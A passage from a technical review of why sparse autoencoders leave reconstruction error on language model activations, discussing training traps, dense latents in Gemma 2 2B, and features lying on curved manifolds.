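The limit on active latents can also distort directions when one feature implies another, as "collie" implies "dog". A correct SAE would use two latents for a collie, but a single latent that combines both directions can reconstruct it equally well and allow another latent to be active. *C²R* (2026) proves that both L1 and TopK favour the combined latent when reconstruction is equal, and proposes a penalty computed across many tokens as a remedy. This fault affects what the latents mean and needn't add any reconstruction error.

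### Spurious minima

Even with a suitable objective, training can stop at a poor solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. The first latent responds equally to both features and has the decoder direction (½, ½), while the second never fires.

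Whichever feature is present, the reconstruction is (½, ½) and the squared error is ½, for a total of 1 over the two features. The correct solution has zero error, but no change to the first latent can lower the total, because one direction cannot reconstruct two perpendicular features. The second latent would have to reconstruct one of them, and it receives no gradient because it never fires.

Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common, in the sense that one exists for every division of the features among the latents that an encoder can produce and in which at least one latent responds to several features. Each trap is a solution with positive error that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. The proof uses an approximation that is accurate when on average no more than one feature is active at a time, far fewer than in real activations. It also doesn't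 establish how often training ends in a trap, which has to be measured by experiment.

In one such experiment, researchers trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Resampling the dead latents, which gives them new starting values, led to a lower final loss. That fits the theory, but training covered only about 123 million tokens, roughly 3% of what Gemma Scope's narrower SAEs received. The result shows that dead latents slow training, but not whether they would still keep the loss high in a fully trained SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar problem in SAEs trained on synthetic data. At an L0 of 15, many latents fired extremely rarely despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them, which suggests that training had reached a poor local minimum.

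Synthetic data also let researchers test directly whether training finds the true features. Tang and colleagues built activations from 1,000 sparse features in 768 dimensions and trained several kinds of SAE with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. TopK and BatchTopK recovered about 85% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none. The JumpReLU result may partly reflect poor tuning, since such SAEs do well elsewhere. Still, all the SAEs received the same activations, so the differences in recovery must come from training.

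Their proposed remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions already known to be features. It raised BatchTopK's recovery of the features not used as anchors from 84.8% to 89.4%. The method requires known features, which are scarce in a real language model.

Low error doesn't guarantee that training has succeeded, either, because training faults can spoil an SAE's latents without raising the error. Tang and colleagues show that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering a single true feature. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that the latents' strengths may be wrong even with perfect reconstruction and a correct dictionary.

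### Initial directions outside the active subspace

Training usually starts from random directions, which is wasteful if the activations hardly vary in many of their dimensions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank. It starts from the singular values of the centred activations, which give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares qᵢ, and

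effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Two singular values give an effective rank of 2 if they are equal, and about 1.38 if their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Across several model families, the effective rank of attention outputs was around 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

A latent whose initial direction lies mostly in the unused dimensions gets small encoder values, so it may never be among the k largest and never receive a gradient. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B had far more dead latents where the effective rank was low. They say the causal mechanism remains unresolved.

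Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, projects the random initial decoder directions onto the singular directions with the most variation and starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. They tested it on attention outputs, using SAEs with up to a million latents. At every width it gave lower error than a plain TopK SAE or one with the auxiliary loss for dead latents. At the largest width, combining the new initialisation with an optimiser that updates only the latents that have just fired reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to less than 1%.

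Dead latents can distort a curve of error against width. An SAE with a million latents, 87% of them dead, has only about 130,000 live ones. If the dead share grows with width, the curve flattens at large widths, even if error still falls steadily with the number of live latents. The auxiliary loss doesn't fully solve this. At the largest width, it left fewer dead latents than the new initialisation alone, but error was higher than with the initialisation alone, so the revived latents contributed little.

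This explanation is weak for the residual stream, however. Wang and colleagues found only marginal gains where activations already use most of their dimensions, and the error floors estimated for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 come from residual-stream SAEs.

### Training data too broad for the width

An SAE may also have too few latents for the variety of its training text, which leaves the rarer features in the error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) restricted the training text rather than adding latents. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical questions and answers, about 195,000 examples totaling 50 million tokens.

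O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs across the whole range of L0, and using their reconstructions also degraded the language model's predictions less. The researchers then used a linear map to predict each error vector from the activation. The map predicted less of the error for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope, which they take as a sign that the medical SAEs had learned features that the general ones missed. They describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. It isn't clear that the nonlinear part shrank, because they also report a higher value for the medical SAEs on their measure of nonlinear error.

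This is good evidence that missing features make up a substantial part of the error in general-purpose SAEs of ordinary width. Whether that counts as a fault of training is partly a matter of definition. The medical SAEs had an easier task, since examination questions in a uniform format vary much less than general text, and they would presumably do worse on other subjects. An SAE for general text would need many more latents to cover every subject as well as these cover medicine, and the fitted curves suggest that extra width brings steadily smaller gains. Restricting the text to a single subject also did not eliminate the error, even with SAEs of up to a million latents. This explanation has most trouble with the nonlinear remainder, because learning more sparse features did not remove it.

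## The view that activations contain dense components

Another explanation is that the cause lies in the language model itself. If part of the activation carries information on almost every token, no SAE with a small L0 can describe the activation completely, even with perfect training.

The argument is that next-token prediction depends on some variables at every token. These include the language of the text, the current topic, the right level of confidence, and how long the sentence has already run, which affects the probability of a full stop. Reserving a direction for such a variable would be more efficient than storing it in superposition, where it would interfere on every token with any feature whose direction overlapped its own. Sun and colleagues reason similarly that a model might store position in the text along one consistent direction, because position is always relevant.

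An SAE can still represent a dense variable with rarely firing latents by dividing the variable's range among many of them. But one of those latents has to fire on each token, so the description of the activation is no sparser than it would be with a single dense latent.

### Few dimensions or many

Whether such a dense component mainly produces dense latents or persistent error depends on how many dimensions it has. Suppose it holds a share V of the variance, spread evenly over D perpendicular directions. Covering one direction on every token recovers V/D of the variance and can cost one active latent per token. (Since strengths can't be negative, a direction with both positive and negative values needs two latents, but only one of them fires at a time.)

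If V is 10% and D is 2, each direction recovers 5% of the variance. If D is 200, each recovers 0.05%. An SAE with an L0 of 60 could use 40 of its active latents on the component with D = 200 and recover 2% of the variance. The other 8% would stay in the error, and only 20 active latents would be left for everything else.

A dense direction is worth a latent only if covering it reduces the error more than another use of that latent would. By Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, raising L0 from 32 to 128 in an SAE with 131,072 latents lowers the error by slightly less than 0.1% of the variance per extra active latent. A direction that recovers 5% of the variance is therefore clearly worth a latent that is always on, while one that recovers 0.05% is not. At high L0, each additional sparse latent reduces the error less, so weaker dense directions become worth covering, which may explain why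 dense latents become more common.

The 2% figure holds if the SAE covers the same 40 directions on every token. If the strengths along the 200 directions are Gaussian and the SAE uses the 40 largest on each token, it recovers about 6.5% of the variance. Each direction is then used on a fifth of tokens, so its two latents each fire on about 10%, the usual threshold for a dense latent. This strategy still leaves more than a third of the component in the error and uses two thirds of the active latents. Adding latents that point between the 200 directions would reduce the error slowly, as it did when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise.

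Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a related result for the L1 penalty. They model the activation on a passage of reasoning as

h = av + bg

Here v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. It is Gaussian, has an average squared length of 1, and varies in D directions perpendicular to v and to one another. The dictionary contains all the correct directions, so anything lost is due to the penalty, not a poorly trained decoder.

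The L1 penalty, with weight λ, reduces the cue's strength from a to a − λ/2, whatever D is. For the other part, the expected squared strength that survives is at most

b² √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√D/(2b)

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 90% of its strength. By the formula, at most 21% of the other part's squared strength survives when D is 200, and at most 0.5% when D is 800. Ma and colleagues show that k must grow almost in proportion to D for a TopK SAE to recover a fixed share of this part. Their TopK bound is too loose to be useful for 40 latents and 200 dimensions.

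The researchers use the theorem to motivate their experiments, not to fully explain how SAEs train. They looked for latents that fired more on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the latents. The result fits the idea that SAEs keep a simple cue and lose the richer variation around it, but the researchers did not measure how many dimensions that variation has.

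The distinction also affects possible remedies. Engels and colleagues, who assume the dense component has too many dimensions for an SAE to learn, suggest adding a low-rank dense side channel: a few directions, separate from the sparse code, that the autoencoder can use on every token. This would free the latents that now cover low-dimensional signals, but it would recover little of a component with hundreds of dimensions unless the channel had about as many dimensions.

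Researchers can examine dense latents individually to see what they respond to. A high-dimensional component would mainly leave reconstruction error rather than a small set of latents to examine, so almost all the direct evidence for dense components comes from low-dimensional ones.

### What the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B respond to

In 2024, Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, and fired more towards the end of the context. The other fired on about 35%, and fired more towards the beginning. The researchers suspected that the TopK rule was suppressing the lower values of both, which would make the underlying signal denser than the latents. They also found latents with nearly opposite directions among the ten densest, and guessed that optimisation had failed, leaving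 one latent to cancel spurious activations of the other. Sun and colleagues later interpreted such antipodal pairs as two halves of a single line.

Sun and colleagues studied dense latents more systematically, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They identified six classes and chose a cutoff for each.

| Class | Measure | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the activation's component along the latent's direction and the distance from a text boundary | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
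| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go in the intended direction | Above 75% |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction that lies in the ten directions with the least effect on output scores | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Number of the 100 tokens a latent most promotes, or most suppresses, that begin with the same character | At least 90 |
| Meaningful-word | AUC for predicting whether the latent fires from whether the token is a content word | Above 0.75 |
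| PC1-aligned | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

To study the position latents, the researchers took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and defined each token's position relative to the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. They measured the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction rather than the latent's own strength, because the direction might encode position even when the latent is below its threshold. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole input appeared throughout the model.

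A rank correlation of 0.4 is a modest requirement, since position then accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ranks. Individual examples are more convincing. One latent in layer 5 responded to the beginnings of paragraphs, and adding newlines that only changed the formatting did not affect it, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks rather than newline characters.

The meaningful-word latents occur mainly in early layers. Sun and colleagues recorded when dense latents fired on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text with a part-of-speech label for every word. No single part of speech predicted the firings well, but a broader category of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents. For a yes-or-no predictor, an AUC of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens on which the latent fires are in the category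 and 80% of the other tokens are outside it. The association is real but has many exceptions, and the researchers chose the broad category only after narrower ones had failed.

Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens that begin with a particular letter. At layer 25, the last one, 114 latents met the criterion, but only 21 of them were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with T. Others are much more specific, such as a latent for tokens beginning with "br", which fires on 0.6% of tokens. Because these latents form a single family whose firing rates extend well below the 10% threshold, they are weaker evidence than the position latents for a separate kind of dense signal.

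The last class in the table concerns the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. Sun and colleagues found that one antipodal pair of dense latents consistently reconstructed PC1, but they did not find the same for other high-variance directions. Most other dense latents lay largely outside the space spanned by even the top five components. The PC1 latents had no obvious meaning, and changing the SAE's width or L0 did not remove them or produce many more. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, PC1 can hold up to 99.9% of the variance in some models and has no unique sparse decomposition. A latent aligned with PC1 may therefore reflect only the large variance along that direction.

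### Latents whose meaning depends on the context

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long runs of consecutive tokens, and what they respond to differs from text to text. One antipodal pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Within each text, the active latent often switched when the main topic changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction such a pair spans works like a register, where the model marks which of the current concepts is active. If so, the latents would be dense because a text nearly always has a current topic.

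To test this, they gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair fired. The model then continued the text three times, once normally, once steered towards the first latent, and once steered towards the second. To steer, they removed the activation's component along the pair's directions and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model judged each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

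The score is the share of changed verdicts that moved in the direction of the steering. If steering only disturbed the text at random, this share should be about half. For two of the pairs, it was 76.5% and 81.5%.

The researchers then had the judge compare the continuations with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For the 11 pairs that performed best in the steering test, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%, or from about 4% to 69% on average. A rise would be expected if the latents had no fixed meaning across texts, but part of it comes from the comparison itself, because any continuation will resemble its own text more than an unrelated one. The steering results are stronger evidence because both sets of phrases in that test come from the same text.

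Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent has a single meaning too abstract to describe easily. Either way, the usual method of interpreting a latent, finding what its examples from many texts have in common, would work badly here.

### How nullspace latents change confidence

A language model's unembedding matrix turns the final normalised activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Directions in the activation that have almost no effect on any score form an approximate null space of the matrix. Sun and colleagues cited earlier evidence that this space nevertheless accounts for a substantial part of the residual stream's norm, and suspected that SAEs use dense latents to reconstruct that part.

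At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents met the criterion for alignment with this space. Three quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40% of the SAE's dense latents. These latents look meaningless by ordinary measures because their firing patterns are hard to interpret and they mostly promote tokens that were rare in the language model's training data.

A direction that barely affects the scores directly can still change the model's confidence through normalisation. Before the unembedding, Gemma applies RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries. Increasing the component in the null space raises the root mean square, so the division shrinks the rest of the activation, including the parts that determine the scores.

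For example, suppose the useful part of an activation has a squared length of 9 and the null-space part has a squared length of 7. The total is 16, so the vector's length is 4. If the squared length of the null-space part grows to 27, the total becomes 36 and the length becomes 6. After normalisation, the useful part is two thirds as large as before. If two candidate tokens had scores of 3 and 0, they now have scores of 2 and 0. Their order stays the same, but the first token's probability falls from 95% to 88%, and the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, rises from 0.19 to 0.37 nats.

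*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) had already described individual neurons that work this way in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. To test whether dense latents capture the same signal, Sun and colleagues held the activation's component along a latent's direction constant, which removes the information in that direction. For some nullspace latents, this changed the entropy of the model's output far more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents. The effect was largest for one antipodal pair, whose activity also correlated strongly with entropy. Removing that pair's direction made the model more confident, as expected from the example.

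They then repeated the intervention with the scaling factor of RMSNorm frozen at its original value, and the change in entropy became much smaller. Freezing the factor would not have reduced a direct effect on the scores, so most of the effect seems to come from normalisation.

This is the best evidence in the study that a dense latent corresponds to something the model uses, because it includes an intervention and a test of the mechanism. It also supports Bushnaq's doubts about automated interpretability scores, because a latent like this would probably score badly even though its direction has a clear function. The result doesn't hold for every nullspace latent, though. Removing some of them hardly changed the entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that these track other signals.

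### Changes from layer to layer

The mix of classes changes across layers. Early layers have latents for types of word and for position in sentences and paragraphs. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and alphabet and nullspace latents become common just before the output. This order is plausible for a model that first processes the text's structure, then processes its content, and finally predicts the next token.

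The number of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, the number of latents that fire on slightly more than 5% or 10% of tokens spikes briefly, but the number that fire on more than 20% does not. Sun and colleagues attribute the spikes to variability in SAE training, although many of these latents are the ones related to parts of speech. So even their own account leaves some role for training in latents near the threshold.

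They also compared the subspaces spanned by latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. For each pair of layers, they calculated the median principal angle, which is near 0° when the two subspaces largely coincide and near 90° when they overlap little. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 shared another, while the last few layers differed from both. Each layer's SAE was trained on different activations, so the agreement suggests that a signal persists in the residual stream.

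For comparison, the researchers chose 100 random sparse latents at each layer and found angles near 90°. But with some 16,000 latents to choose from, a random sample from one layer is unlikely to include the counterparts of a random sample from another, so the angles would be large even if every sparse feature persisted. The comparison therefore doesn't show that dense signals are more stable across layers than sparse ones.

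### What the taxonomy leaves unexplained

Sun and colleagues say they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Their detailed analysis also covers only one language model, with a single SAE width and sparsity level for each layer. They suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would be a fault of training. There is not yet a reliable way to tell these apart from latents that represent a dense signal.

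Even where the underlying signal is dense, the latents may not line up with the variables that the model represents, as in Bushnaq's example of a position on a plane. Suppose that two variables, p and q, lie along perpendicular directions u and v. Then

pu + qv = ½(p + q)(u + v) + ½(p − q)(u − v)

An SAE can therefore represent the pair equally well with latents for the sum and the difference. If p and q were rarely active, sparsity would favor the original directions, because a token with only p would need one latent instead of two. But if both variables have values on every token, both descriptions need two latents, so sparsity favors neither. In Gemma, for instance, latents for position in a sentence and in a paragraph are hard to distinguish, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some of them may combine the two.

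This would explain the differences between random seeds in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly finds that latents which rarely recur across seeds, whether dense or not, concentrate in relatively low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. In a toy model with known low-rank features, training recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

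If dense latents are often arbitrary combinations of meaningful signals, tests on single latents will miss some of those signals, and the share of dense latents that Sun and colleagues explained will underestimate the share that carry them. But that possibility makes the dense view harder to refute, because its defenders can blame any uninterpretable latent on a poor choice of axes. Tests on whole subspaces would avoid this problem if researchers specify in advance which variables they expect to find.

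### Dense latents in other models

Evidence from a different kind of dictionary suggests that some dense signals are not specific to SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units. This kind of network predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of rebuilding its own input. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest units. Many of the densest units concerned tokenisation or grammar, including ones for content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end.

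Chen and Batson were surprised that such units existed. Larger dictionaries tend to split broad units into more specific ones, so the two expected the dense units to split in a dictionary of 30 million. The dense units did not split, which is some evidence that the signals are dense in the model itself. However, the notes are informal and cover ten units, and the interpretations are the researchers' best guesses.

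In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for latents tied to a single language in Llama 3.2 1B. Their TopK SAEs had 131,000 latents per layer and a k of 32. A latent qualified if it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and if its firing rate in each of the 14 other languages was below half of its highest rate. Of about two million latents across all layers, 540 qualified, most of them in the middle and late layers.

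Interventions support the link to language. Suppressing the latents for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had relatively little effect on other languages. Adding these latents' directions while the model generated text without a prompt could shift its output towards that language. Counting which language's latents fired also identified the language of a text about as accurately as fastText, a standard classifier.

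These latents are dense in a narrower sense than those in Gemma, because Andrylie and colleagues measured density within one language. If a latent fires on 15% of Thai tokens and on nothing else, and Thai makes up 1% of a mixed collection of text, the latent fires on only 0.15% of all tokens and would count as sparse. The SAEs also take MLP outputs as input, whereas researchers have estimated the error floors on the residual stream. The study still shows that a latent can fire often throughout a text and have a specific meaning, and that whether it counts as dense can depend on the text used to measure it.

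## The view that features lie on curves and surfaces

Features could be sparse without each having a single direction. The superposition hypothesis assumes both that features are sparse and that each has one direction, with only its strength varying. But a feature such as the day of the week or the year also has a value, and a language model may place the possible values along a curve or surface, known as a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) calls the general version of this idea the weak linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of points on nearly perpendicular manifolds, only some of which are rays (single directions with varying strength).

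An SAE can only combine straight directions. It can use enough latents to span the flat space that contains a manifold, or it can cover the manifold with latents that each represent a small region, which researchers call tiling. Tiling leaves some error even if training is perfect and the activations have no dense component.

### A worked example with a circle

Suppose that a feature places the activation at the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle of radius 1, with every angle θ equally likely. An SAE has n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and only one can be active at a time. The best choice is the latent with the nearest direction. If φ is the angle between that direction and the activation, the best strength is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. Since φ varies evenly between −π/n and π/n, the mean squared error is

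E(n) = ½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n), or about π²/(3n²) for large n

The variance of the circle is 1, so E(n) is also the FVU.

| Latents | FVU | Share of the circle covered by each latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.050 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.013 | 6.3% |
| 32 | 0.003 | 3.1% |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number removes it. (If the activation only ever took seven positions, one for each day, seven latents would be enough. The error comes from positions in between, such as late on a Friday.)

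The SAE can reconstruct the circle exactly with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, if two can be active at once. For the point at 30°, it activates the right-hand latent at a strength of 0.87 and the upward one at 0.5. Three latents 120° apart would also be enough, but two would not, because strengths can't be negative.

With a penalty of λ per active latent, the loss is 2λ for spanning the plane and λ + E(n) for tiling, so tiling has the lower loss once E(n) falls below λ. If λ = 0.1, spanning the plane gives a loss of 0.2, while tiling gives 0.28 with four latents and 0.15 with eight. The sparsity penalty itself therefore favors tiling in wide SAEs.

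The same manifold can therefore produce either dense latents or error. Four latents that span the plane leave no error, but each fires on half of the tokens where the feature is present, so all four are dense if the feature is present on more than a fifth of all tokens. Sixteen tiling latents leave some error, but none of them is dense even if the feature is present on every token.

### When tiling crowds out other features

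Latents that tile a manifold are not available for other features. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They assume that every latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss of an SAE with N latents is then

Σᵢ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature, which is proportional to i^−(1+a), and nᵢ is the number of latents it gets. In the earlier simple case, one latent was enough for each feature. Now suppose that further latents keep reducing L, so that L(n) = n^−c.

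In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the loss equally on every feature that has any. That reduction is proportional to pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+c), so nᵢ must be proportional to i^−(1+a)/(1+c). There are two cases:

- If c is greater than a, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^−a, just as it does for straight features.
- If c is less than a, the most common manifolds take most of the latents. The number of features learned grows only as N^((1+c)/(1+a)), and the loss falls as N^−c.

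With a = 0.5 and c = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features, and halving the loss takes about a million times as many latents. The loss falls so slowly that it could be mistaken for an error floor. A single manifold can be enough to make an SAE learn far fewer features than it has latents. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

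Michaud and colleagues then trained small SAEs on artificial manifolds to see how the loss falls in practice. ReLU SAEs tiled a circle, and their loss kept falling until they had dozens of latents. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, c was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

But when the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, which is the spanning solution. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the best argument that manifolds don't cause harmful scaling in practice.

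The change probably occurs because ReLU and JumpReLU latents have fixed thresholds. On a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.9 selects the points within 26° of the latent's direction. At radius 2 it selects points up to 63° away, and at radius 0.5 it selects none, so no fixed threshold selects the same narrow arc at every radius. A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold and could still choose the nearest direction at any radius. The experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU, so the reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

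### Evidence of tiling in real SAEs

Nobody knows the values of a and c for a real language model. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, firing frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 and −0.57, which Michaud and colleagues take to suggest that a is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1+a), so these slopes imply instead that a is between −0.43 and −0.26, which would be the harmless case. The steeper slopes that Peter and Søgaard measured would put a between 0 and 0.2, near the value of c for the hollow spheres. Both estimates assume that latents match features one to one, which would be false if tiling occurs.

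A more direct test is to look for latents that point in nearly the same direction, as they would if many of them tiled one small manifold. For SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues compared each decoder direction with its nearest neighbour. Similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE examined closely, every such neighbour was dead, so these pairs weren't tiling a manifold. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold earlier in training.

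This test can detect only fine tiling. Evenly spaced latents on a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 with their neighbors only when there are at least 26, and manifolds with more dimensions need far more. The results make it unlikely that huge numbers of latents tile a few simple curves, but they don't rule out coarser tiling of many manifolds. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs scale in the harmful way.

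### Geometry and scaling across layers

If curvature makes activations hard to reconstruct, SAEs should do worse at layers where the activations curve more. Zaher and colleagues tested this with the 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from their scaling fits. At each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they collected 50,000 activations, found each one's nearest neighbours, and calculated four averages:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. The estimate uses the ratio between the distances to a point's second-nearest and nearest neighbours, which tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions.
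- Multi-scale curvature compares how well a flat approximation fits small and large neighbourhoods. If it misses 20% of the variance among the nearest 30 points and 35% among the nearest 200, the curvature is 0.15.
- Tangent variation measures how much the best flat approximation rotates from one point to the next.
- Heterogeneity measures how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

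They compared these measures with the exponent from the power law without a floor, at an L0 of 50. Multi-scale curvature alone accounted for 98% of the exponent's variation across the 26 layers of the smaller model and 93% across the 42 layers of the larger one. Extra width helped less at layers with more curvature. A formula fitted to either model also predicted the other's exponents well.

Geometry and the exponent both change smoothly with depth, so they could correlate even if they were unrelated. To check this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variance in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. The best curve based on depth alone did worse than guessing the mean in the smaller model and explained 18% in the larger one. But a flexible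 curve in depth fitted to all the layers explained 99% of the variation, and geometry could not predict the rest. The evidence for geometry therefore rests on its better predictions for held-out blocks.

The evidence about the floor itself is much weaker, because the match with dimension and curvature is based on only three layers in each model. A measure unrelated to the floor would rank three layers correctly in both models one time in 36, and the study compared four measures, which makes a chance match more likely.

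An experiment on 150 artificial manifolds separated the effects of dimension and curvature, which rise and fall together in Gemma. Each manifold had 4 to 16 dimensions and an independently chosen amount of bending, and the SAEs had an L0 of 32 and up to 4,096 latents. Among the curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in error at the largest width, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

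### Limits of the geometric explanation

Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature leaves error at any dictionary width when L0 is below d + d(d+1)/2, where d is the manifold's dimension. That sum is the number of directions needed to describe a small patch of the manifold, including how it bends. The circle is a counterexample. It has d = 1, so one active latent meets the condition, yet the error approaches zero as the dictionary gets wider, because each latent covers a smaller and therefore flatter piece of the circle.

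The decline could still be too slow to observe. The Gemma layers with estimated floors have intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26. In 20 dimensions, halving the size of every piece takes about a million times as many pieces. Curvature could therefore produce an apparent floor at every practical width, even if no true floor exists.

A more serious problem is that the four measures describe whole activations, not individual features. A larger neighbourhood is likely to include tokens with different active features, which add variance in new directions, so the activations could appear curved even if every feature were straight. A dense component with many dimensions would also raise the intrinsic dimension. The correlations across layers show that the arrangement of activations matters for SAEs, but not that curved features are the reason. They also come from one family of models and one collection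 of SAEs, the widest of which may be undertrained.

### How SAEs represent known concepts

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies individual manifolds using prompts that vary one concept at a time, such as "They are 40 years old" with different ages or "The date is" followed by different years. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface.

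The researchers distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the flat space around the manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and the latents rarely fire together. In dilution, several overlapping latents fire in each region, and the whole group is much larger than necessary.

They first tested SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of points from 4 of 48 known manifolds. As L0 rose from 3 to 25, the SAEs went from mixing unrelated manifolds to capture, and then to dilution. One measure of capture peaked at an L0 near 4, but groups of latents that belonged together were easiest to identify at an L0 of 8 to 16. The higher range is more plausible because spanning four of these manifolds takes about ten active latents on average. Dilution began when L0 was higher than necessary, so it may result partly from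 a poor choice of L0 in training, as well as from curvature.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, with roughly 33,000 or 66,000 latents. They added latents to the reconstruction of each manifold one at a time, starting with those that explained the most variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions in the subspace containing the manifold, which indicates dilution. Some excess is expected, since spanning the subspace can take up to two latents per dimension. On the years manifold, some latents responded to the last digit and fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

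Bhalla and colleagues also tried to identify which latents belong to the same manifold. For colours, days and temperature, they could do this from how often latents fired together, but not from how similar their decoder directions were. This weakens the nearest-neighbour test on Gemma, because latents can share a manifold without having similar decoder directions.

The study shows how SAEs divide up manifolds, but Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much of the unexplained variance, about 15% for most of the SAEs, came from curved features. They stress that an SAE can tile a manifold and still reconstruct it well. The prompts also make manifolds easier to find, since activations that change with only one variable will trace out some kind of curve almost by construction. The researchers call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope.

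### Whether the curvature matters to the model

A curve in the activations might have no role in the model's computation. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along the manifolds in small steps. Moving along the temperature manifold, for example, smoothly changed the model's probabilities for words from "freezing" to "burning". This shows that position on the manifold affects the output. But moving along a straight line could also change the output smoothly, so the result doesn't show that the model relies on the curve.

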